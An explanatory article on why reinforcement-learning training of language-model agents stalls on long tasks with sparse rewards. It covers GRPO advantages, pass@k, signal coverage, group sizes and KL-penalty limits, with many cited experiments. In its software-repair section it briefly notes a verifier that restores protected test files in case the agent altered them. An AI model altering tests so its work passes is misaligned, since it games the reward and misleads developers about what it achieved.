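# Exploration limits in training language-model agents on long tasks

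## How agents learn by trial and reward, and why they must first stumble on success

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts, a scorer rates the result, and a training procedure makes the actions behind good results more likely. Developers have applied it to large language models at scale since InstructGPT in 2022 (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). In that early work, the model wrote one answer and received one score. Developers now train agents, which are language models that run commands, read the output and continue until they finish a job or run out of budget. A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it needs before anyone can score it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the older problem as having a horizon of one step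 and an agent's problem as having a horizon of many steps, in which the agent sees only part of the world it acts on.

Training by trial and reward can strengthen only behaviour that the model has already produced. If an agent never completes a task, it never earns the reward for completing it, and training has no successful attempt to make more likely. Exploration is the search for behaviour worth rewarding. On a task with dozens of dependent steps and a single score at the end, an agent can explore for an entire training run without finding any.

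### A software repair, from issue to score

Suppose a user reports that a program's date function crashes on 29 February. The agent receives the report and a working copy of the code repository. Its first action might be a command that searches the files for the function, and the environment (here a sealed-off computer with the repository on it) returns a list of matches. One action and the environment's response make up a turn. In later turns, the agent opens a file, edits it and runs some tests, until it submits a patch, its proposed set of changes. The complete record of actions and responses is called a rollout or trajectory.

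The base model is the model before this training begins. It has usually been trained on a lot of code, and often in other ways too. The policy is the same model viewed as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The smallest action is one token, a word or fragment of a word, so the probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model samples tokens at random according to these probabilities, so two rollouts of the same task diverge, and training relies on this variation to explore. For example, one rollout may open the right file on its second turn while another spends thirty turns in the wrong module.

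A verifier then checks whether the rollout succeeded. In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), it starts a fresh container, resets the repository, applies the agent's patch, restores the protected test files in case the agent has altered them, and runs the tests. The rollout earns 1 if every test that the bug broke now passes and every test that passed before still passes, and 0 otherwise. This single score, given at the end, is an outcome reward. A patch that fixes the crash but breaks one unrelated test scores 0, the same as an empty patch. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this all-or-nothing score a standard recipe for software agents but objects that it erases the difference between partly correct patches. The score is attractive because it measures what the developer wants.

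### One training step

Training alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the model. In a typical setup, the baseline in *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws 16 repair tasks at each step and makes eight independent attempts at each, for a total of 128 rollouts. Every attempt needs its own copy of the environment so that one agent's edits don't spoil another's work.

For the second half, most developers of agents use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*. GRPO compares the rollouts of one task with each other. If the n rollouts in a group earn rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

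Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁…rₙ) / (standard deviation of r₁…rₙ).

If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The update adjusts the model to make the tokens the agent wrote in the two successful rollouts more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It excludes text from the environment because the agent did not choose it. Each of the agent's tokens in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful repair becomes more likely along with the edit that fixed the bug. Training separates useful actions from useless ones only over many rollouts.

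*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) derives that when only one of the n attempts in a group succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1). With n = 8, that is 2.65, against −0.38 for each failure, so a single lucky attempt dominates what the model learns from the task.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every difference from it are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so an implementation needs a rule to avoid dividing by zero. Under any sensible rule, all the advantages are 0 and the reward supplies no gradient, which means no direction in which to change the model. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves an exact version of this. With k successes among G rollouts, the update equals the contrast between the average successful and the average failed rollout,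 multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success, and 0 for none. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, discards groups that all succeed or all fail and samples more tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups. This keeps each update useful but does nothing for the tasks in the discarded groups.

Like GRPO, PPO (proximal policy optimization) can stall when every attempt at a task fails. Wolfe notes that the developers of GLM-5.2, a large language model, moved to PPO for long tasks because their system splits very long rollouts into varying numbers of pieces, which makes group comparison awkward. PPO can learn from a single attempt because it trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well a rollout will go, and compares the result with that prediction. But if every attempt scores 0, an accurate critic predicts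 0, and the difference is again 0.

Many recipes add one more term, the KL penalty, which grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Pu and colleagues keep the base model as the reference throughout. They add the penalty because agents revisit a small pool of tasks many times, and without it the model's choices tend to narrow until the rollouts in a group barely differ. When all eight rollouts in a group fail, the penalty is the only term that still changes the policy, and it moves the policy back towards the base model's behaviour. Other recipes drop the penalty, particularly when fresh tasks are plentiful.

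*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes what happens when successes are missing. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 repair tasks with an outcome reward and no KL penalty. In nearly every group, all the rollouts scored zero. Within about thirty steps, the model's choices had lost almost all their variety and its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens. After five rounds of changes, including a KL penalty, the run stayed stable to step 146, but the model still solved essentially no more bugs than at the start, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

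Liufu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Before training, it already resolved 27.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repository issues, and GRPO raised that to 38.9%. The two projects also differ in model generation, tools and number of training tasks (4,518 against 280), so the comparison cannot show that the starting success rate caused the difference in results. It does show that parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model will produce any successes for training to reinforce.

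### Counting success over several attempts

Since training draws several attempts per task, the average success rate is only part of what a developer needs to know. The usual companion is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A task that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@8 of 7.7%, so a group of eight will usually contain no success. (The related quantity for training, signal coverage, is the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure.)

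Nobody knows p exactly, and inserting a measured success rate into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an unbiased estimator instead. Make n attempts, with n at least k, count the c that succeed, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. With 20 attempts, 3 successes and k = 5, the estimator gives 0.60, while the shortcut with p = 0.15 gives 0.56. The shortcut errs low on average. For a score over a whole benchmark, one averages the estimates across tasks.

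The success rate can rise substantially with the number of attempts, k. A version of Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 37.7% of their 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 77.5% with 100. The second figure assumes there is a way to recognise a correct sample, as a verifier does during training. It also depends on how randomly the model samples. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best setting for 100 attempts was far more random than the best setting for one.

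*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimator assumes independent draws from the model for the same prompt. A second attempt that starts with the error messages from the first breaks this assumption, so Liufu and colleagues use a different name for their two-attempt results, in which the agent sees why its first patch failed.

### The combination lock

The difficulty of finding a first success long predates language models, and the textbook example is a combination lock. The player makes H choices in a row, each between two options. One sequence opens the lock and earns a reward of 1. Every other sequence earns 0, with no hint about which choice was wrong. A player who picks at random succeeds once in 2ᴴ attempts on average, which is about a thousand attempts for ten steps, a million for twenty and a billion for thirty. Practice does not help before the first success, because every failure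 earns the same reward. For a GRPO learner that samples attempts in groups of eight, the chance that a given group contains a success on a twenty-step lock would be about one in 131,000.

A pretrained model does not pick at random. It has seen bug reports followed by fixes, and a search for the failing function is a likely first move for it without any reward. Suppose it makes the right choice at each step with probability q, independently of the others. It then opens the lock with probability qᴴ:

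| Steps (H) | Random choice (q = 0.5) | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.003% | 37% |

Good guesses turn a hopeless search into an easy one at twenty steps, but at a hundred steps, a model that is right nine times in ten at each step succeeds only about once in 38,000 attempts. Guesses can also hurt. If a twenty-step task requires an unusual move that a random player would make half the time but the model makes only once in a thousand times, the model's success rate can't exceed one in a thousand, however well it handles the other nineteen steps.

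Repairing real code is easier than opening the lock, because many different patches pass the same tests and an agent that edits the wrong file can notice and undo the edit. The table therefore exaggerates how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, but an agent still has to get every necessary step right in one rollout.

### Learning a long game from nothing

A recent experiment in the video game Craftax shows how much practice an agent can need when it starts with no prior knowledge. In Craftax, which is used for research, a player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and fights down through the levels of a dungeon. The game has 67 achievements, and an episode can last 100,000 steps. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a small network of 14 million parameters from scratch with PPO. After 20 billion steps, the agent reached dungeon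 level 6 and collected 71% of the maximum reward. For comparison, one of the game's creators, who knew its mechanics well, needed roughly five hours of play to complete every achievement in one run for the first time, according to the Craftax project page.

Cornelisse also measured how often an untrained network reaches achievements by accident. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, it placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. A thousand episodes are too few to tell whether an achievement is impossible or happens once in ten thousand episodes, but later achievements depend on earlier ones, so the chance of reaching them by luck shrinks with each step, as in the lock example. The agent got as far as it did because Craftax gives a reward the first time an episode reaches each achievement. Wood is needed to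 make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to mine stone, so the agent faced a series of short locks with a reward for opening each one. If the game had rewarded only defeating the final boss, the untrained network would have had nothing to learn from.

Developers of language-model agents cannot run trial and error on this scale. At 100 turns per rollout, 20 billion turns would take 200 million rollouts. With as many rollouts per training step as Liufu and colleagues use, that would be about 1.5 million steps, whereas they compare their training curves over the first 70 steps.

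Pretraining has to make up the difference, and it can make up a lot of it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose coding agents a single instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in Minecraft. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. These numbers can't be compared directly with results from Craftax, because it is a different game and the Minecraft agents controlled their players through a programming library instead of single key presses. Still, the agents did not have to discover by chance that wood comes before stone, because they began with plausible plans and their failures were over the details.

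Anyone who trains a language-model agent on long tasks therefore faces three limits. First, the reward is sparse. The agent receives a single score at the end, so training has no signal to learn from until an attempt succeeds. Second, the horizon is long, so complete successes are rarer and each attempt takes more computation. Third, the base model spends most of its attempts on familiar strategies and few or none on others. The search starts from base-model coverage, which is the probability that the base model gives to the behaviours that would succeed. Researchers dispute whether training can carry an agent beyond what its base model would eventually have found by repeated sampling. The limits also compound, since a strategy that the model seldom tries may never reach the verifier on a task with many steps.

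## Measuring whether a task gives any learning signal

To check whether tasks are likely to produce any successes, a developer can have the base model attempt each one several times before paying for a training run. A short formula turns the measured success rate into signal coverage, the chance that a group of attempts includes both successes and failures. The same formula gives the group size a task needs.

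### Running the pilot

In a pilot for *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training. On 51.4% of the problems, the model got either all eight answers right or all eight wrong. With eight answers per group and problems drawn at random, training would therefore have initially used about half its computation on groups with no gradient.

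An agent's attempt at a long task takes far more compute than an answer to a mathematics problem, so a pilot can save compute by estimating a single success rate, p, for each difficulty level. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps by writing Python code, has three levels. The developer samples tasks from each level and runs the base model with the tools, turn limit and sampling temperature planned for training. Attempts that end because a server crashed should not count as failures. Pu and colleagues report that their AppWorld runs stalled at about 47% of tasks solved while server faults were silently corrupting episodes. After they stabilised the servers, comparable training recipes reached 73–74%.

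If attempts succeed independently with probability p, all n attempts in a group succeed with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. What remains is the signal coverage:

coverage = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate (p) | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 27% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

Coverage is low when a task is too hard for the model and when the model has mastered it, so the same task can give no learning signal early in training and again later.

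A pilot with no successes is hard to interpret. A model with a success rate p of 5% has about a two-in-three chance of failing all eight of its attempts at a task. Zero successes in N attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 3/N, so it takes about 300 straight failures to show that p is below 1%. No number of failures shows that p is exactly zero. If p is tiny, sampling a larger group of attempts can still produce a learning signal, but if p is zero, as Koyluoglu points out, no way of selecting tasks creates a gradient.

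### Choosing a group size

On a hard task, pⁿ is negligible, so a target coverage of τ requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 1 − τ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 5%, reaching 80% coverage takes 32 attempts, and reaching 90% takes 45. When p is small, 80% coverage takes about 1.6/p attempts, so halving the success rate roughly doubles the required group size. Pu and colleagues, who proposed this rule, treat the result as a minimum to compare with the hardware budget, because a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of p.

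The rule measures signal per group, but compute use depends on the number of rollouts. Four groups of eight contain as many rollouts as one group of 32, and if the policy doesn't change between them, they have the same 81% chance of containing at least one success. The model still learns something from a task that yields a mixed group a third of the time, if training returns to it often. The case for large groups therefore also depends on how well each update uses the successes in its rollouts.

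Small groups give an erratic learning signal on tasks with low success rates. In a group of n rollouts with k successes, the mean reward is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n, so each success has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure one of −√(k/(n − k)). With k = 1, the success has an advantage of √(n − 1), which is n − 1 times the size of each failure's. With a success rate of p = 5% and n = 8, about 66% of groups contain no success, 28% contain one and 6% contain more. About five in six of the groups that give any signal therefore depend on a single successful rollout. The next time the task is sampled, the group may contain no success, or one that took a different route.

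In a group of 32, a lone success has an even larger advantage, 5.57, but it is only one of 32 rollouts. The multiplier on the group's update falls from 0.33 to 0.17 by Bay and Yearick's formula. Groups with a lone success also make up a smaller share of the useful groups. Pu and colleagues write that enlarging the group makes this share small, but at p = 5% it is still 40%.

### How length changes the required group

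Suppose a task consists of subgoals that the agent must all reach, each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The group size needed for 80% coverage then grows very quickly with length:

| Subgoals | Success rate | Coverage, n = 8 | Coverage, n = 32 | Rollouts for 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 60% | 97% | 15 |
| 20 | 1.15% | 9% | 31% | 139 |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.1% | 0.4% | about 12,100 |

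Each additional subgoal multiplies the required group size by about 1.25. At 80% coverage, a group of 8 can handle tasks with up to 7 subgoals and a group of 32 up to 13, so quadrupling the computation adds six subgoals.

Making each step more reliable helps far more. If the probability of completing each subgoal rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the 40-subgoal task needs 109 rollouts instead of 12,100. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this relation: an agent with step accuracy q completes tasks of length ln(s)/ln(q) with success rate s. At a success rate of one half, that length is about 3 steps for q = 0.8, 7 for q = 0.9 and 69 for q = 0.99.

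### When steps and attempts are not independent

Sinha and colleagues state that this formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and does not depend on earlier steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The subgoal table relies on the same two assumptions, neither of which holds for real agents.

The required group can be much smaller if the agent can recover from failures. Suppose it notices half of its failed subgoals and can retry each of those once, with the same 0.8 chance of success. Its chance of reaching each subgoal rises to 0.88, and its chance of completing the 40-subgoal task rises to 0.6%. Reaching 80% coverage then takes a group of 267, which is still large but about 45 times smaller than without recovery.

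Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named a word each turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before each answer did not show this effect.

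The opening steps of a task can become harder when the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which the 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Three further experiments, one on a different model, found an effect in the same direction, and the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of it. A developer should therefore run the pilot on full-length tasks, because a success rate extrapolated from short ones may be too high.

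Results across many real tasks seem to suggest the opposite. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, so success would fall exponentially with task length. Ord later concluded that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on, so agents do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. Zhao shows that the data don't establish this, because the combined curve would show the same decline even if each task had its own constant failure rate, as long as some tasks were harder than others.

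Differences between tasks of the same nominal difficulty strongly affect coverage. Suppose an agent reaches 80% of subgoals on average, and each rollout reaches either all of its subgoals or none. If four rollouts in five succeed on every task, even a task with 40 subgoals has an 80% success rate, and a group of eight rollouts is mixed 83% of the time. If the agent instead always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth, the average success rate is still 80%, but every group is uniform and coverage is zero.

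Real agents lean towards the second pattern. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all the results agreed in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. *Where to Start, How to Move* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in training. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 38% of tasks in the main category of BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. If every task had a 38% chance of being solved on each attempt, all 16 attempts in a group would fail about once in 2,000 groups. At the first measurement in ordinary GRPO training, all the attempts failed in 43% of groups. The 38% comes from evaluation and the 43% from training, but a modest difference in conditions could not produce a gap this large.

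Calculating coverage from the average success rate for a whole difficulty level therefore overstates it. If the average is 5% because half the tasks have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, groups of 32 have an average coverage of 48%, rather than the 81% calculated from the average. Any spread around the same average has this effect. When a developer can run n attempts at each task in a sample, counting the tasks with mixed results is safer because it estimates coverage for groups of n directly.

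### The CANOPY experiments

In September 2026, Pu and colleagues published the most direct test of these ideas on long tasks. They argue that developers have blamed outcome rewards for two avoidable problems. The first, which they call signal starvation, occurs when groups are too small to contain successes on hard tasks. The second is policy drift, the narrowing of the model's choices that their KL penalty is meant to counter.

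Their recipe, CANOPY, addresses both. They trained Qwen3-14B for 90 steps on 90 AppWorld tasks, including some from the hardest level. At each step, the model attempted every task 32 times, and a single update used all 2,880 rollouts, each up to 50 turns long. A rollout earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test. The KL penalty was light, and every token the agent wrote had equal weight, regardless of the rollout's length. On 168 test tasks, the average success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5%, and allowing more turns at test time raised it further. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps, and the hardest tasks kept producing groups with both successes and failures long after the model had mastered the easier ones.

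To see which parts mattered, they retrained the model with one setting changed at a time:

| Change to the recipe | Success rate on test tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Two updates per batch, each on half of it | 62.1% | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| No tasks from the hardest level | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | −5.4 |

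Replacing the all-or-nothing score with partial credit lowered performance by only 1.8 points. Pu and colleagues ran each variant once, so it is unclear how much the results would change with a different random seed in training. They estimate that randomness in the evaluation adds an error of about half a point. The two largest differences are unlikely to be noise, but the differences of five to seven points are less certain.

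The group-size result is also not a clean test of signal coverage. The run with groups of eight took the same number of steps as the full recipe but used only a quarter as many rollouts (64,800 against 259,200). Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal computation the most important open check on their central claim. Their logs also show that, by the end, the run with groups of eight was earning 93% of the maximum reward on its training tasks. It had found solutions to nearly all of them, so a lasting shortage of successes cannot explain the 16-point loss on the test tasks. Small groups may instead have led the model to solutions that carried over less well to new tasks.

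It is also hard to tell why making two updates per batch gives worse results. The second update learns from rollouts produced by a slightly older policy, but this variant also makes twice as many updates and bases each on half as many rollouts. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

Their runs with and without the KL penalty learned almost identically for the first half of training. After about step 70, the run without it lost nearly all the variety in its choices and stopped improving on the validation tasks. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on hard mathematics problems, where training was more stable without a KL penalty. Two differences could explain the conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues added or removed the penalty together with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied choices, and they suspect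 that the bonus caused the instability. CANOPY has no such bonus. Cheng and colleagues also trained on about 5,000 hard problems, so their model was less likely to settle into habits than one that saw the same 90 tasks at every step.

Pu and colleagues also tested their recipe on software repair, training Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks and excluding every repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified. They limited groups to 16 rollouts because each rollout took more compute. They also used a stronger KL penalty and a small negative reward for attempts that produced no usable patch. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. This shows that the recipe works on repair, but they did not repeat the ablations there, so it doesn't show that large groups caused the improvement. The model also solved 31% of tasks on average before this training, so it was not close to lacking a learning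 signal.

### Why LOOP found the hardest tasks harmful

The benefit of keeping the hardest tasks contradicts an earlier result on the same benchmark. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner, Huval and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld with the LOOP method. They found that including the hardest level hurt, so they left it out. Apple's released training command uses only the two easier levels, with six rollouts per task.

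Pu and colleagues explain the difference by group size. With a 5% success rate, a group of six contains a success only 26% of the time, so hard tasks would mostly give no learning signal and occasionally produce a sharp jump. This explanation does not fit LOOP well, because LOOP rewarded the fraction of tests passed, so six failed attempts could still earn different rewards and produce a gradient. LOOP also does not amplify the whole group's update when successes are rare, because it compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group without dividing by the standard deviation. A lone success among five complete failures would have an advantage of 1 and each failure one of −0.2, so the success would still count five times as much as any one failure.

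Group size is a plausible but so far unproven part of the answer, partly because Pu and colleagues did not test small groups without the hardest tasks. They tested large groups with those tasks (79.5%), large groups without them (73.5%) and small groups with them (63.1%). If small groups without them scored above 63.1%, hard tasks would be harmful in small groups and useful in large ones, as the explanation requires. If they scored lower, the cause would have to be another difference between the studies, such as the base model, the reward or the number of updates per batch.

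Cheng and colleagues provide the equal-computation comparison that CANOPY lacks, though on mathematics problems with a single answer instead of agent tasks. They varied the group size from 8 upwards while counting the total number of rollouts. With a large budget, groups of more than eight did better on both easy and hard problems. On hard problems, where the base model succeeded in at most one attempt in 16, larger groups mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. But the best group size stopped growing sooner than on easy problems, and groups of 512 gave a worse final result. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the coverage formula alone, since harder problems need larger groups. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups spend most of their rollouts on problems that remain unsolved, when the same rollouts could be used for more updates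 on problems the model can solve.

They also describe how, when a model trains on many problems at once, an update that helps with one can damage its performance on another. Even in the easy set, the model's success rate on some problems it could originally solve fell to near zero by the end of training. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems. Under LOOP's reward, training on hard tasks in groups of six might have caused this kind of damage even if there was no shortage of gradient, but the evidence for the effect comes from mathematics.

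### Coverage and final performance

Near-zero coverage is a good reason not to start a training run, but high coverage does not guarantee that training will work. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's performance. However, the measurements come from successive checkpoints, and an improving model will fail every attempt on fewer problems whatever caused the improvement.

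Experiments that change the share of mixed groups are more informative, but their results are less consistent. Kim and colleagues compared GRPO with DAPO, which replaces uniform groups with new samples, using the same total number of rollouts. DAPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 52.0% to 58.7% but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's from 54.3% to 42.0%. The replaced rollouts count towards the total, so DAPO makes fewer updates, and a new sample from the same policy may also fail.

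*Why2Speak* (2026), which trains a model to learn when to act and when to abstain, gives the clearest evidence that reducing the share of uniform groups does not always improve performance. In one run, about 15 of every 16 groups were uniform and performance had stalled. Doubling the group size to 16, raising the sampling temperature and training for longer cut the uniform groups to about 3 in 16, but performance on held-out examples stayed in about the same range.

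## Checking what the base model can already reach

If a pilot produces no successes, it is still unclear whether more attempts would help. That depends on base-model coverage, which also limits what later training can achieve. This limit has an exact form when training includes a KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one task, and let y stand for a complete rollout with reward r(y). Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

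(average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over rollouts from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, multiply the base model's probability of each rollout by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale:

π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_base(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

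β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself. The derivation treats a rollout as one choice, which is exact if the environment always replies to the same actions in the same way. If its replies vary, the formula applies to each action separately, with the reward replaced by the penalised value of continuing after that action.

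With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). It also leaves the proportions among successful rollouts unchanged. If the base model fixes a bug in one way 99 times as often as in another, so does the optimal policy. The table gives the success rate under π*:

| Base model's success rate | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
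| 1 in 1 million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.002% | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer can get past the limit imposed by a given β by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π_base(y) × exp(t × r(y)/β). Two rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one at β = 0.05, but additional rounds never change the last row of the table.

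### Zero probability and very small probability

A language model almost never gives a rollout a probability of exactly zero, though people who argue that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond its base model often rely on that last row. The function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text that the generation rules permit has one too, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. True zeros come from outside the model. For example, a sampling setting may discard unlikely tokens, or the set of tools may lack a necessary command, and a developer can change both.

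The formula describes where training would end up with unlimited data. In practice, a GRPO learner can move towards a rare success only after sampling one. Suppose the base model solves a task once in a million attempts. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy would solve it almost every time. But the full CANOPY run made 2,880 attempts at each of its tasks, which at that success rate would have only a 0.3% chance of including a success.

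Researchers use the word "support" in three ways, which adds to the confusion. In mathematics, it means the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, use it for problems on which the base model's chance of a correct response falls no faster than polynomially as the response gets longer. They prove, for a simplified model, that the number of reward queries is manageable for those problems but may grow exponentially with length when the base model does little better than random guessing. Wu and colleagues call a question out of support when neither the base model nor the trained one solves it within a fixed number of attempts, often several thousand. The claim that training cannot leave the base model's support is true but almost uninformative under the mathematical definition, while under the other two it concerns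 how much sampling is needed to find correct responses.

Training on one task can also make a rare behaviour on another task more likely, even if that behaviour is never sampled, because the model uses some of the same weights for both. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), a small model had learned arithmetic word problems of up to ten operations but almost never solved problems of 15 to 20 operations, even in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations also raised its pass@128 on the 15-to-20-operation problems.

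### What a rare success costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how many samples a training algorithm must draw, however cleverly it explores. They measure base-model coverage by the coefficient

C = the largest value of π*(y)/π_base(y) over all prompts and responses,

so a large C means poor coverage. For a single task with a reward of 1 or 0, C is the success rate under π* divided by the base model's success rate. At β = 0.1 and a base success rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 957, close to the 1,000 attempts that a first success takes on average. At 1 in a million, it is only about 21,600, because the penalty holds the optimal policy to a success rate of 2.2%.

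The lower bound means, roughly, that on some problems no algorithm can find a near-optimal policy without drawing about C samples, or a number exponential in 1/β if that is smaller. The only exception is an algorithm that scores a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses one prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that response turns up, which takes about C draws. Or it can search for model parameters that make the response likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of parameters.

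The bound is on the number of responses sampled, not the number scored. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that draws many responses but scores only those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored, so the number of scores it needs does not depend on C. This would help where a person has to judge each answer. The saving would be smaller for a software agent, because producing a rollout usually takes more resources than scoring it.

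The result makes it implausible that a better loss function alone could make training succeed from a base model with very poor coverage. It doesn't show that any particular real task is hopeless, because it concerns the hardest problems in a class and the analysis covers models in which only the last layer learns. The algorithm in the analysis also learns about responses only by sampling them, whereas a real agent can read an error message halfway through a rollout, and a developer can show it part of a solution.

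C can grow exponentially with the length of the response. If the optimal policy is only twice as likely as the base model to make the right choice at each step, the ratio for the whole response is 2ᴴ after H steps, or about a million for a lock with 20 steps. As a proof of concept, Foster and colleagues describe a second algorithm whose computation depends on the ratio at each step instead. The algorithm must be able to return to an earlier point in a response and continue from there, and the optimal policy must have a form that the model can represent one step at a time.

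Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee that training will be efficient either. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which the base model finds the best response within six draws on average, yet basic policy-gradient training takes exponentially many steps to get close to the optimum. The average reward rises throughout, but the best response first becomes extremely rare. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this drop, but regularly resetting the reference model does. The drop can't happen on a single task with a reward of 1 or 0, because the average reward is then the success rate. It requires intermediate rewards, so it is a risk to consider when giving partial credit.

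### Diagnosing a task with no successes

When sampling produces no correct solution, a developer who already has one can measure how likely the base model is to generate it. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each point. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of reasoning traces written by Claude Sonnet 4 under their 1.5-billion-parameter base model. It was 1.70 on competition problems that the base model could solve but its trained successor could not, and 8.76 on problems that neither could solve.

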